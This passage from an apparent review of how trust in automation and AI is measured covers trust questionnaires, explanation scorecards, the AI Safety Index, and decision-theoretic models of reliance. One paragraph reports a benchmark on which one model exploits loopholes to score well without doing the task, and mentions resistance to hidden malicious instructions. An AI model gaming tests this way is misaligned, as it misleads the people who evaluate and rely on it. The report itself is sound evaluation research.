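Behavioural measures can also be at fault. *Dissociation of subjective and objective measures of trust in vehicle automation* (Petkac, Sato and colleagues, 2025) compared two groups of drivers, 25 people in total, in a simulated automated car. The researchers told one group to keep their hands on the steering wheel and the other only to be ready to take over. The groups gave similar trust ratings, but the first group held their hands higher on the wheel, which the researchers interpreted as lower trust. The difference may therefore show that drivers followed instructions. In the second group, drivers who reported less distrust held their hands higher, the opposite of what the measure assumes.

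### A study that could settle the question

A decisive experiment would have to change trust without changing the machine. Researchers could give everyone the same automation, with the same reliability, and randomly tell some participants that it had an excellent record and others that its record was mixed. If the first group used it more, the difference could not come from the machine's performance. Before each block of decisions, participants would rate their trust in each function of the system and their confidence in doing the same task by hand.

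The experiment would also need to vary workload at random, let people refuse the automation, and penalise mistakes, for example by deducting money. Several hundred participants would be enough to detect a weak link between trust and use across people, and recording many decisions from each would let researchers test whether someone uses the machine more at moments when they trust it more. Patton asks researchers to publish both measures and their correlation even when use is not their main interest, which would keep null results from going unreported.

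People who report more trust in a machine might use it more when they have time to choose, but not when they are overloaded. A trust questionnaire could then help predict use in routine work but not in an emergency. If reported trust did not predict use even at a low workload, developers would have to observe people with a system to learn whether they would use it.

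## Scorecards that rate the machine

Scorecards rate the machine, unlike questionnaires and records of behaviour, which measure the person using it. Supporters of scorecards think people trust a system too much or too little largely because they lack good information about it. On this view, people who know what a system does well, where it fails and what it was built for will trust it about as much as it deserves.

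The Überlingen collision supports this view, because the two crews' manuals gave conflicting accounts of TCAS. A standard card with a line on what to do when a controller contradicts TCAS would have given both crews the same answer. A line on how often the system mistook friendly aircraft for missiles could likewise have helped the Patriot crew in Kuwait. A card is also available before anyone has used the system, when people otherwise have little more than its reputation to judge it by.

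### How a scorecard works

Each item on a scorecard covers one property of the system, such as how often it is wrong or whether it can explain its output. The rating may be a tick, a category or a number, and ideally rests on evidence the reader can look up, such as a test result. Developers who rate their own system know it best but have an interest in a good rating, while outside raters are more impartial but may have only public documents. The reader might be a buyer comparing products, an official certifying a system, or an operator about to use it.

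A transparency standard from the engineering organisation IEEE includes a simple scorecard for end users. According to *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025), a system scores 0 if it offers no transparency and 1 if users get general information about how it works. It scores 3 if it can answer "why?" about a specific case, 4 if it can answer "what if?", and 5 if it continuously adapts its explanations to the user. The standard has separate scales for other groups, including safety certifiers and accident investigators, who need different information.

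A scorecard's designers must also decide whether to add up the ratings. Totals are easy to compare, but a high rating on one item can offset a low rating on another. Suppose one navigation aid scores 5 out of 5 on four items and 1 on working in fog, for a total of 21, while another scores 4 on all five, for a total of 20. A captain sailing into fog should choose the second aid, despite its lower total.

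### The Trust Scorecard

Nagy, Miller and Nagy (2024), in *Investigating Common Factors Needed for Consumers to Trust AI/ML*, looked for items that would suit every machine-learning system and every kind of reader. Their work belongs to a defence research programme run by Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. They started from TP 8864, a US Navy document that sets out 14 tasks for developing AI rigorously, from writing requirements to testing. They turned its guidance into questions about how people perceive AI, what they need from it and what experience they have of it, and sorted the resulting factors into three categories:

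- Calibration covers the machine's strengths and limitations, which developers establish by testing. It has 12 factors, including safety, reliability, human oversight and proof. (The word refers here to testing the machine, not to matching trust to trustworthiness.)
- Experience covers how well the machine fits the way its users already work, which affects the training they need. Its four factors are positive history, past usage, adequate training and expectations.
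- Fatality covers the reasons behind recommendations that could cost lives. The paper does not name individual factors for this category.

The researchers then surveyed people at two events, one on AI products and one on autonomous vehicles and vessels. Flyers in the dining hall invited attendees to answer on their phones. They received 81 responses from 79 people. Of these responses, 43 came from developers, 13 from operators, who control a machine directly, and 25 from users, who rely on its results without controlling it.

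The three groups' average answers differed significantly on only one of 16 questions. Operators and users came close to agreeing completely that the AI needs to be able to adapt when things go wrong, while developers only somewhat agreed. Developers may have been thinking of safety doctrine, which, according to Nagy and colleagues, does not allow a system to adapt while consumers are using it. A system that changes in use is no longer the one engineers tested. The researchers suggest a rating for adaptability could therefore cause mistrust.

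This difference is unlikely to be due to chance. With 16 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, there is a 56% chance of at least one false positive if the groups agree about everything. But the result for adaptability (p < 0.001) would pass a threshold 16 times stricter.

The other 15 results do not prove that the three groups agree, because failing to find a difference does not rule one out, but Nagy and colleagues take them as a sign that one card could serve all three. If developers and operators really differed by half a standard deviation on some question, a simple comparison of 43 developers with 13 operators would detect this only about one time in three. The difference would have to be about 0.9 standard deviations for the comparison to detect it four times out of five. Even if the two groups' sample averages had been identical, the 95% confidence interval for the difference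 would have extended about 0.6 standard deviations either side of zero, so a sizeable disagreement would still have been possible.

To show agreement, researchers must decide in advance the largest difference they would consider unimportant, then collect enough answers to rule out anything larger. If they chose 0.3 standard deviations, they would need roughly 190 people in each group. Nagy and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was small and self-selected, and call the study an initial step.

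The survey has a second problem that a larger sample would not solve. Some questions were about attitudes, such as whether respondents feel safe around AI, and two people could give the same answer but want different evidence on a card. The respondents also did not see a finished card, because the researchers have not yet worked out how to present test results on it clearly. The survey therefore cannot show that reading the card would correct anyone's trust.

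In their written answers, all three groups said they wanted strong evidence from observation or testing. Users and operators generally also wanted experience of working with the system, which no scorecard can give them.

### The Explanation Scorecard

Hoffman, Jalaeian and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating machine-generated explanations*, rate a system only on how much its explanations help people work out for themselves how it behaves. Their card came out of a US defence research programme on explainable AI, in which many systems gave users little more than hints. The table illustrates the card's seven levels with an invented program that detects fake hotel reviews.

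| Level | What the user gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Null | Nothing | The program labels a review "fake" |
| 1. Surface features | What the AI looked at | It highlights the words that counted most |
| 2. Successes | Cases it got right | It shows fake reviews that it caught |
| 3. Failures | Cases it got wrong | It shows genuine reviews that it labelled fake |
| 4. AI reasoning | How it decides | It states the rule it applied |
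| 5. Diagnosis of failures | Why it got cases wrong | It explains that very short reviews mislead it |
| 6. Exploration | A way to test changes | The user edits a review and sees whether the label changes |
| 7. Interactive adaptation | A way to improve the system | The user corrects it, and its explanations improve |

A system's score is the highest level that any part of its explanation reaches. One that highlights words, shows its successes and states its rule scores 4. Systems do not need to offer everything at the lower levels to reach a higher one. The levels are ranks, so a system at Level 6 is not twice as explanatory as one at Level 3.

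According to Hoffman and colleagues, explanations at Levels 1 and 2 may make people more confident in a system without giving them good reason to be. Examples of failures, at Level 3, serve as warnings. The highlighted words that Schemmer's team showed people in their hotel review experiment would be at Level 1.

However, the scoring rule can hide the absence of information that guards against over-trust. Two of the published systems the researchers scored reached Level 6 without offering anything at Levels 3 or 5, which cover failures. Another, a tool for clinicians planning surgery, reached Level 6 because users could change a patient's details and see a new prediction, although it told them little about how each change affected the outcome. A card can therefore mislead in the same way as a total score, even if nobody calculates one.

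Three of the researchers used the levels to score 34 systems from reports on explainable AI. The first two initially agreed on only about half of the systems, and on 70% after discussion. After a third rater joined and the team refined the definitions of the levels, agreement between pairs of raters ranged from 70% to 87%, and a final discussion resolved the remaining disagreements. New raters might agree less, because the team revised the definitions while scoring these same systems.

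The card does not measure accuracy, so a program that is often wrong could still reach Level 7. It also does not show whether better explanations lead to better trust, a question that Hoffman and colleagues leave to future experiments. Of the 165 reports they started with, only 11 described experiments with human participants.

### A scoresheet without numbers

Winikoff and colleagues criticise Hoffman's card for reducing each system to a single number. Their own scoresheet has no numbers. It consists of boxes to tick, a few choices between categories and space for notes, in four parts:

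- Basic information records whether the source code and training data are available, and whether people can consult the developers and trusted experts in the field.
- Veracity records whether explanations reflect the system's real reasons, and what steps the developers took to make sure of this.
- Global explanations cover how the system works in general and how well, including its risks and the situations in which people should not use it.
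- Local explanations cover individual outputs. The assessor records which kinds of question the system can answer, such as "why?", "why not?" and "what would have to change?", and whether it states its confidence.

Before filling in the sheet, assessors identify who will need the explanations, what for, and what could go wrong. Someone with a robot helper at home needs less detail than the agency that certifies the robot. Assessors then ask the developers for the answers or test the system themselves.

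Veracity is the most important addition to Hoffman's card, because a convincing but false explanation can be worse than none. One way to test veracity is to find two cases that the system treats differently and check whether its explanation could account for the difference. Suppose a bank's program rejects one applicant and accepts another with the same income. If the program explains the rejection only by income, its explanation must be incomplete.

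Winikoff and colleagues tried the sheet on six systems, four of which appear in the table.

| System | Do explanations reflect the real reasons? | Can it explain individual outputs? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, recommending travel activities | Unknown | Yes, in answer to many kinds of question |
| AI that generates medical scans | Not applicable | No, it gives only a confidence level |
| Planner for a service robot | Yes, they come from its own log | Yes, but developers must assemble them by hand |
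| Simulated search-and-rescue drones | Yes, they come from its own log | Yes, automatically |

ChatGPT produced explanations better than the researchers expected, but they found no information on whether those explanations were true. It might score as high as Level 6 on Hoffman's card, because a user can ask what would change its recommendation. On the scoresheet, a reader can see that ChatGPT gives many answers and that nobody has shown them to be reliable.

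This detail makes two sheets harder to compare. A buyer who wants reliable explanations would rank the robot planner and ChatGPT differently from one who wants automatic explanations, and each has to make that judgement themselves. Only Winikoff's team has used the sheet so far, so there is no evidence that other assessors would fill it in the same way or that readers would draw the right conclusions from it.

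### A scorecard for AI companies

People who use a general-purpose AI model often cannot inspect it, so some judge the company behind it instead. They are mostly judging what Lee and See call purpose and process, meaning why the developers built the system and how carefully they built it. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, is a non-profit organisation that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven experts reviewed evidence up to 3 June 2026, consisting of public documents and survey answers from the companies that responded. Each expert graded every area from A+ to F and decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged the grades. The table shows five of the companies.

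| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Z.ai | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall grade | C+ | C | C | D− | F |
| Overall score (maximum 4.3) | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | F | D− |
| Current harms | B− | C | C | C− | F |
| Safety frameworks | B− | C+ | C | D− | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C− | F | F |
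| Information sharing | B+ | B− | B− | D | D |

The overall grades hide weak areas. Anthropic came first with a C+ but got a D+ for existential safety, which concerns plans for keeping very advanced AI under control. Z.ai ranked above xAI but did worse on risk assessment and safety frameworks. Readers can see these differences only because the institute publishes grades for each area, but it keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so readers can't tell how each reviewer weighed the evidence.

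Letter grades can also make small differences look large and hide larger ones. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, though its score was only 0.02 below the 2.3 needed for a C+. Google DeepMind also got a C, with a score 0.27 lower than OpenAI's.

Missing information affects the ranking too. The five companies that answered the institute's survey took the top five places. Safer companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also gave reviewers more evidence, and taking part is one of the 37 indicators. Mistral, a French company whose models anyone can download and modify, came last. It objected that the framework did not suit its approach, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that the institute had contacted Mistral many times and received no answer to the survey. His reply explains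 why reviewers had little information, but does not address the objection that the indicators may not suit companies like Mistral.

Ratings can also go out of date. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause development if their models came close to certain danger thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as evidence that the industry's voluntary safety system was eroding. An older scorecard would still have given the companies credit for the original pledges. A machine's rating can likewise become outdated when its developer updates the software.

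A company's grade is a poor guide to any one of its products. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a tracker that the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026 to compare individual models on 17 benchmarks. One benchmark measures how often a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so 62.8% of the time, compared with 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. But two other Google models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, were the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they processed. How safe Google's models look therefore depends on the model and the risk.

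### An experiment on disclosing a system's limitations

These cards can correct trust only if people read about a system's weaknesses and adjust their trust accordingly. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested a simple version of this with 418 people in the UK who were not medical experts. Participants judged an AI system that looks for melanoma, a skin cancer, in photographs. For each of 15 cases, they saw the image, a melanoma score, a score for how reliable the prediction was likely to be, and a map of the image areas that had influenced the prediction. They then rated their trust in the prediction and estimated its accuracy, with a bonus for the best estimates.

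The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five introductions. The first group saw no examples, the second saw predictions the AI made with high confidence, the third saw predictions it made with low confidence, and the fourth saw one of each. The fifth group also saw one of each, and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could drastically change the prediction even though the lesion was the same.

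People who learned about this weakness trusted the predictions more than those who had seen no examples, with average trust of 0.73 compared with 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also estimated the system's accuracy to be about six percentage points higher. Both differences remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for people's general readiness to trust AI and other characteristics. A 30-item questionnaire about trust in the system as a whole showed a similar gap, but it was no longer significant after the same adjustment.

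The experiment does not explain the rise. People may have taken the disclosure as a sign of honesty, or felt they understood the system better. The warning may also have had less effect because the researchers told every group afterwards that AI can reach conclusions differently from humans without its predictions being less valid.

Higher trust could still have been better calibrated if participants had been too sceptical to begin with. To check this, Ventura's team measured how far each person's ratings were from six indicators of the system's actual performance. The introductions explained only about 3% of the variation in these distances, while the set of 15 cases a person saw explained 31% for trust and 33% for estimated accuracy.

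The researchers conclude that the cases people see matter more than what they learn beforehand. That may be true, but the comparison overstates the difference. The AI performed better on some sets of cases than on others, so the gap between trust and performance would have varied between sets even if everyone had given the same trust rating. The set of cases explained only 6.4% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves, close to the 5.4% that the introductions added.

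People's trust also did not become better calibrated as they worked through the cases, but they had little chance to learn because the researchers did not reveal which predictions were correct.

The experiment is only indirect evidence about scorecards, because participants read about one weakness in an introduction and had no structured summary of evidence to consult while working. They also rated the predictions without having to act on them, so the experiment cannot show whether disclosure changed reliance. It does undermine the assumption that people who learn of a weakness will lower their trust accordingly. Ventura and colleagues suggest that judging a system properly requires much more involvement from users than reading information in advance.

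### What a card would have to tell its readers

One reply is that warnings need to be specific. In the example of 100 decisions, the machine was right 80 times and the person 70 times. A user who saw only these figures would do best to follow the machine every time, which would raise their score from 78 to 80. To score higher than 80, the user would have to know which of the 40 disagreements the machine was likely to get wrong. A card could help if the machine's errors followed a pattern, for example if it often misjudged very short reviews. If the errors were random, the card could add nothing useful beyond the overall error rate.

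Another reply is that a card's main readers may not be the system's users. Winikoff and colleagues expect organisations to use their scoresheet to choose between systems, or to specify what a new one must be able to explain. A bank buying a loan program has time to study the evidence and can refuse to buy, unlike a clerk with a queue of applicants. Participants in the experiment on melanoma predictions were closer to the clerk's position than the bank's. But organisations do not always act on evidence either, as the US Army showed when it kept Patriot's automatic default.

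Scorecards that influence buyers also give developers a reason to design for the score. Adding a feature that lets users edit the input could take a program from Level 1 to Level 6 on Hoffman's card without making its predictions more accurate. Companies can similarly improve their standing by publishing safety documents. The Future of Life Institute found that several had published fuller safety frameworks, but some of these lacked measurable thresholds or independent audits.

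Defenders answer that competing for a good score is an advantage if the card measures the right things. iAfrica reports that Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, hopes its tracker will start a "race to the top" on safety. Hoffman and colleagues also want their levels to guide developers in designing explanations. The defence is stronger for items that outsiders test than for items that developers report themselves, because it is harder to fake resistance to thousands of attacks that someone else chooses than to publish a policy. But even independent tests can lose their value if developers learn what is in them and prepare only for those cases.

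A scorecard can also help researchers, even if it never changes a reader's mind. Its performance items could provide the independent evidence researchers need to show that people over-trust a system, but only if the system was tested in the conditions in which people use it. If engineers had tested a navigation aid only in clear weather, a captain who rightly doubted it in fog would appear to under-trust it.

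## What makes trust irrational

To call a person's trust in automation irrational, researchers need a standard for how much trust would have been right. A captain who doubts a navigation aid in fog, for example, may be wiser than a colleague who trusts it because of its record in clear weather. Researchers use three standards, and the same user can meet one and fail another.

### Three yardsticks

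The simplest way to judge trust is to compare it with the machine's reliability. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023) examined 65 papers in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* and found several versions of this comparison. In the most exact version, trust is appropriate if a person's estimate of the chance that a system will do its job equals the real chance. For example, trust in an 80% accurate machine is appropriate if the person expects it to be right 80% of the time.

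A person's trust can match a system's trustworthiness by accident. A shopper might trust a website because it looks polished, and the site might happen to deserve that trust. Mehrotra and colleagues therefore reserve the term "warranted trust" for trust caused by the system's trustworthiness. Even when people know how accurate a system is, how they should use its advice also depends on their own accuracy. If two users know that a machine is right 80% of the time, one who is right 90% of the time alone should treat its advice very differently from one who is right 60% of the time.

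Many researchers instead use the traditional view of appropriate reliance, which holds that people should follow correct advice and reject incorrect advice. One definition in the review is the share of tasks in which participants did this. This means judging decisions with hindsight, by whether the advice turned out to be correct.

Decision theorists prefer to compare a person's score with the rational benchmark, which is the score an ideal decision-maker would get with the same information. Anyone who reaches this benchmark has used the machine rationally, even if some of their decisions turned out badly.

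### What hindsight gets wrong

Judging decisions by their outcomes means blaming people for things they could not have known. Fok and Weld (2023) ask in *In Search of Verifiability* whether it was a mistake to see the best doctor in the world if the treatment happened to fail. They also imagine two identical loan applications for which an AI gives the same recommendation. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so in hindsight following the advice was right in one case and wrong in the other, although no lender could have told the applications apart.

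Judging reliance by hindsight is most misleading when the machine is very accurate. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time, an unsure person should follow the AI. On the rare occasion when the AI is wrong, a researcher who looks only at the outcome would record over-reliance, even though following the AI was rational.

In the example of 100 decisions, a user with perfect hindsight would follow the machine in exactly the 25 disagreements where it was right and score 95. Only that user could reach 100% on both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance.

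Judging reliance in hindsight can also make very different results look equally good. Fok and Weld describe Avery and Blake, who classify images into 1,000 categories with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Its explanations let both see immediately whether it is right. Avery is 80% accurate alone and Blake 50%. Both accept the AI's correct answers and reject its wrong ones, so their reliance looks faultless in hindsight, yet Avery ends up 82% accurate and Blake 55%.

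Fok and Weld propose judging the person's strategy. Reliance is appropriate if people follow whichever they should expect to do better, themselves or the automation, even if the choice turns out to be wrong. What they should expect depends on what they know. Someone who knows only the past records should always follow the one with the better record. A photographer who also knows that automatic exposure fails in snow can override the camera there and trust it elsewhere. A user who knows that a cautious AI rarely raises false alarms can accept its positive results and check only the negative ones. This rule is fairer, but it doesn't yet include a way to score people.

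### The framework of Guo and colleagues

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, turned the idea into a calculation. They treat each decision as a choice between two recommendations, the person's own first answer and the machine's. Like the two reliance ratios, their measure covers only disagreements:

reliance level = Pr(final answer is the machine's | the machine's answer differs from the person's)

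They then calculate three reference scores:

- The rational baseline (R₀) is the score from always using the person's answers or always using the machine's, whichever is higher. An ideal decision-maker who knew only the two average scores could do no better.
- The rational benchmark (R) is the expected score of an ideal decision-maker who sees each case and both answers, knows how likely each answer is to be right, and picks the better bet every time. The share of disagreements in which this decision-maker follows the machine is the appropriate reliance level. Users above that level over-rely, and users below it under-rely.
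- The mis-reliant benchmark (Rᵐ) is the best score for someone with the same knowledge who must follow the machine exactly as often as the real user did. This person ranks the disagreements by how much the machine's answer is to be preferred, then follows it from the top of the list until they reach the user's rate.

The gap between the benchmark and the user's actual score (B) can then be split in two:

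reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) ÷ (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) ÷ (R − R₀)

Reliance loss comes from following the machine too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both by R − R₀, the most that people could gain by combining their own answers with the machine's instead of using the better set throughout. This lets researchers compare experiments that use different scoring systems.

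Losses are measured in points because relying on the machine too much or too little does not always lower the score. If the person and the machine were both guessing, every level of reliance would produce the same score, so a user far from the "appropriate" level would lose nothing.

### The 100 decisions with a confidence signal

Suppose the machine now labels each answer as high or low confidence. In 20 of the 40 disagreements, its confidence is high, and the machine is right 17 times and the person 3 times. In the other 20, its confidence is low, and the machine is right 8 times and the person 12 times. The ideal decision-maker follows the machine when its confidence is high and keeps the person's answer when it is low.

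The real user is the same as before. They followed the machine in 30 of the 40 disagreements and scored 78.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| User's reliance level | 30 ÷ 40 | 75% |
| Appropriate reliance level | 20 ÷ 40 | 50% |
| Rational baseline | The higher of 70 and 80 | 80 |
| Rational benchmark | 55 + 17 + 12 | 84 |
| Mis-reliant benchmark | 55 + 17 + 4 + 6 | 82 |
| Actual score | 55 + 19 + 4 | 78 |
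| Reliance loss | (84 − 82) ÷ (84 − 80) | 0.5 |
| Discrimination loss | (82 − 78) ÷ (84 − 80) | 1.0 |

The 55 in each sum is the number of cases that both the person and the machine get right. To reach 75% reliance, the constrained decision-maker has to follow the machine in all 20 high-confidence cases and 10 of the low-confidence ones. They cannot tell the low-confidence cases apart, so on average they get 4 right of the 10 where they follow the machine and 6 right of the 10 where they keep the person's answer.

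The user scored six points below the benchmark, losing two to over-reliance and four to failing to tell good advice from bad. Someone who followed the machine in a random three-quarters of the disagreements would score 77.5 on average, so this user's choice of when to follow it was barely better than chance.

Relying less would gain the user two points only if they already knew which advice to drop. If they cut their reliance to the appropriate 50% but still chose cases at random, their expected score would fall to 75. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that attempts to reduce one loss will probably affect the other.

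### Too much reliance on a machine that does better alone

The user's reliance level of 75% is well above the appropriate 50%, so they over-relied on the machine. This could be mistaken for under-reliance, because the user scored 78 and would have scored 80 by following the machine every time.

Guo and colleagues found the same contradiction in published research. When people working with an AI do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, the result suggests that they should have followed the AI more. But when researchers look at individual decisions, they often find that most of the loss came from accepting wrong advice, which they call over-reliance.

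In the example, following the machine every time would add two points to the user's score, while following it only when its confidence is high would add six. The user therefore relies on the machine too much compared with its best use, even though relying on it completely would be better than what they do now.

Whether a user's reliance is appropriate also depends on what the user could see. Without the confidence labels, or anything else to distinguish one disagreement from another, the appropriate reliance level would be 100%, so the same user making the same choices would be under-relying.

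### What the reanalysed experiments show

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three earlier experiments. The first was Lai and Tan's study of fake hotel reviews, in which the AI was far more accurate than the participants. The benchmark was only slightly above the baseline, so even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little by using the participants' own answers. Guo and colleagues conclude that the task was a poor choice for studying whether people and AI do better together.

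Their method did show differences between the ways of presenting the AI's advice. Participants who saw the AI's overall accuracy had about the same reliance loss as those who saw a heatmap of the most influential words, but less discrimination loss, apparently because the accuracy figure helped them choose when to follow the AI.

In the second experiment, Bansal and colleagues (2021) gave people multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test, with advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. People with AI advice scored higher than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations to the advice did not improve their scores. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. Guo's team found that participants followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would, but that this reduced their performance very little.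 Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. If so, persuading people to trust the AI less would have improved their performance very little.

The third was by Fogliato and colleagues (2021), who asked people to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some participants saw the AI's prediction from the start, while others made their own prediction first and could then revise it. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy. In the reanalysis, those who predicted first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Predicting first seems to have brought people closer to the right amount of reliance without helping them choose when to rely on the AI.

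These results depend on how Guo and colleagues estimated the benchmark. When nearly every case is different, as with hotel reviews, researchers cannot observe how often the machine is right in identical cases. The main analysis therefore treated the observed outcomes as the true probabilities, which sets an upper limit on the benchmark. For unique cases, this lets the ideal decision-maker use hindsight. In the 100 decisions, it would raise the benchmark from 84 to 95 and the mis-reliant benchmark from 82 to 90, so the user's discrimination loss would grow from 4 points to 12.

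To address this risk, Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with a more cautious estimate. They grouped similar cases, worked out the best choice for each group and checked the results on data they had held back. Their conclusions held, so the finding that discrimination matters more than the amount of reliance in the law school test is fairly secure, though the exact size of the difference is less certain.

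More recent work supports the finding about discrimination but not the impression that people generally over-rely. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 41,000 decisions in ten datasets, some from the same three experiments. People adopted the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it correctly contradicted them, and kept their own answer 80% of the time when it wrongly contradicted them. They were somewhat more willing to accept good advice than bad, but they accepted too little advice overall, since the AI was right in 77% of cases.

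The experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* had a similar result. The AI was right in 75% of trials. Participants overrode it in 30.5% of trials, and about two-thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. Participants were right in about 64% of trials, so they would have done better by always following the AI.

Berger's team measured discrimination with d′, the measure Dixon and colleagues used for alarms. It measures how well people told correct advice from incorrect advice, but not how well they could have done with the information they had. A low d′ may mean that they ignored useful clues or that there were none. Researchers can distinguish the two cases with the framework of Guo and colleagues, provided they can estimate how well people could have done.

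### Known probabilities and agreed costs

An ideal decision-maker needs to know how likely each outcome is and how bad each mistake would be. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that researchers may call people biased only if they gave them enough information to work out the best decision. For example, carrying an umbrella because the forecast makes rain likely is not an error, even if the day stays dry. Researchers also can't call someone's choice an error if they never told that person what the forecast meant or how bad getting wet would be.

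Most experiments fail this test. Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of decisions made with AI, 39 of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of the 39 gave participants enough information in at least one condition, and another four were described in too little detail to tell.

They illustrate the problem with an imaginary study in which people decide whether to book flights. An AI predicts delays and shows a confidence figure, and participants lose 50 cents for each mistake. The researchers find that explanations make people follow wrong predictions more often, and report over-reliance. But they never told participants how common delays were, or whether the confidence figure took account of the particular prediction as well as the details of the flight. Participants had to guess, and the researchers counted their guesses as errors. The study could show that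 explanations changed behaviour, but not that the behaviour was irrational.

The costs of mistakes matter just as much. Under another payment scheme that Hullman and colleagues describe, participants earn 50 cents for booking a punctual flight and lose a dollar for booking a delayed one. They earn 80 cents for refusing a delayed flight and lose 50 cents for refusing a punctual one. The best policy is then to refuse any flight with more than a 36% chance of delay. If both mistakes cost the same, the threshold is 50%. A participant who refuses a flight with a 40% chance of delay is therefore right under the first scheme but would be wrong if both mistakes cost the same. In 25 of the 39 studies, researchers scored decisions by a different rule from the one they had used to pay participants.

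Changing the penalties for mistakes can turn over-reliance into under-reliance. Suppose the 100 decisions are about hotel reviews, and in all 20 low-confidence disagreements the machine calls a review fake and the person calls it genuine. Following the machine would delete 12 genuine reviews, and overruling it would let through 8 fakes. If each mistake loses one point, overruling is better. If letting a fake through loses two points, overruling loses 16 points and following loses 12. The ideal decision-maker would follow the machine in all 40 disagreements, and the user's 75% would be too low.

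Outside the laboratory, users often don't know how accurate their source is. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) points out that there is then no single correct way to revise a belief, because the correct revision depends on what one assumes about the source. In the paper's experiment, 377 people estimated the chance that a person in a photograph was over 21, saw an AI's recommendation and estimated again. About half had received details of the AI's training and accuracy.

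The two groups responded similarly. People changed their estimates most when the AI contradicted a belief they were confident in, and hardly at all when it confirmed one. Someone applying Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs, would generally change their estimate more when unsure than when confident. Giving people the probabilities makes it fair to compare them with an ideal decision-maker, but does not make them follow Bayes' rule.

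Hullman and colleagues reply that they use the ideal decision-maker as a benchmark for measuring errors, and do not expect people to be perfectly rational. They name four places where an error can occur. In the flight study, a participant might start with the wrong idea of how common delays are, misread the display, revise their belief by the wrong amount, or have the right belief and still choose the wrong action. Each error calls for a different remedy. Whether an error occurred is a separate question from which psychological biases caused it.

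### When low trust is reasonable

Some philosophers argue that people should simply replace their own judgement with that of a more reliable authority, because mixing the two risks making them less accurate. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, considers this argument for AI and rejects it. He proposes that people should normally defer to an AI with a demonstrated advantage, but treat its output as one reason among others and withhold deference in four situations:

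- The question lies outside the area in which someone has validated the AI.
- There is evidence that the AI is biased or makes recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees.
- The user has relevant information that the AI probably did not consider.

On this view, someone who gives little weight to a system with no demonstrated record is being reasonable, even if the system later proves excellent. An ideal decision-maker without performance data might be just as cautious. If trust is judged against the system's actual reliability, though, the same person trusts it too little.

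Over the 100 decisions, the user who tried to combine the machine's answers with their own judgement did worse than if they had always deferred to the machine. Lange's view is better in principle for people who can recognise the exceptions. People who cannot may make fewer errors by always deferring, but they would also lose the practice that might teach them to recognise exceptions.

Distrust can be reasonable even when a system's reliability is beyond doubt. Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025), in *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, imagine a health insurer that uses a program's estimates of people's risk of illness to raise premiums or refuse cover. Independent agencies have certified the program. A customer may still have good reason to distrust it, because the insurer would profit from overestimating the risk, even if the insurer does not do so.

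The program's accuracy cannot determine whether the customer's distrust is irrational, because the customer and the insurer want different things. A benchmark that scored decisions by the insurer's profits would count the customer's resistance as a mistake. In Lee and See's terms, the customer doubts the program's purpose, not its performance. Researchers who call the customer irrational would first have to justify whose interests they are using to judge the decision.

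### Whether calibration is the right aim

Benk and Sokol (2026) argue in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that researchers should not treat trust calibration as a general aim. In their example, a hiker reaches a fork in a foggy trail as a thunderstorm approaches, and an AI tool correctly identifies the left path as shorter. The hiker takes it, finds no trees for shelter, slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. The recommendation was trustworthy and the hiker trusted it, but we can infer little from this about whether the decision was good.

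Benk and Sokol distinguish "small-world" from "large-world" problems. In a small world, people know the options and possible outcomes, and they know or can find out the probabilities. In a large world, people may not know all the options, what might happen or even what they want. Benk and Sokol note that Leonard Savage, whose theory underlies the rational benchmark, thought it "ridiculous" to apply the theory to large-world problems.

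They argue against calibration in large worlds because they think it makes three assumptions. The first is that someone can tell whether the machine's output is correct. This is possible for the length of a path, but not for whether a walker will be hurt on it. The second is that the standard is stable, but advice from an AI may change what a person wants. The third is that the choice has already been framed. Asking only whether the hiker trusted the tool ignores that they could also have waited for the fog to clear, turned back or called someone more experienced.

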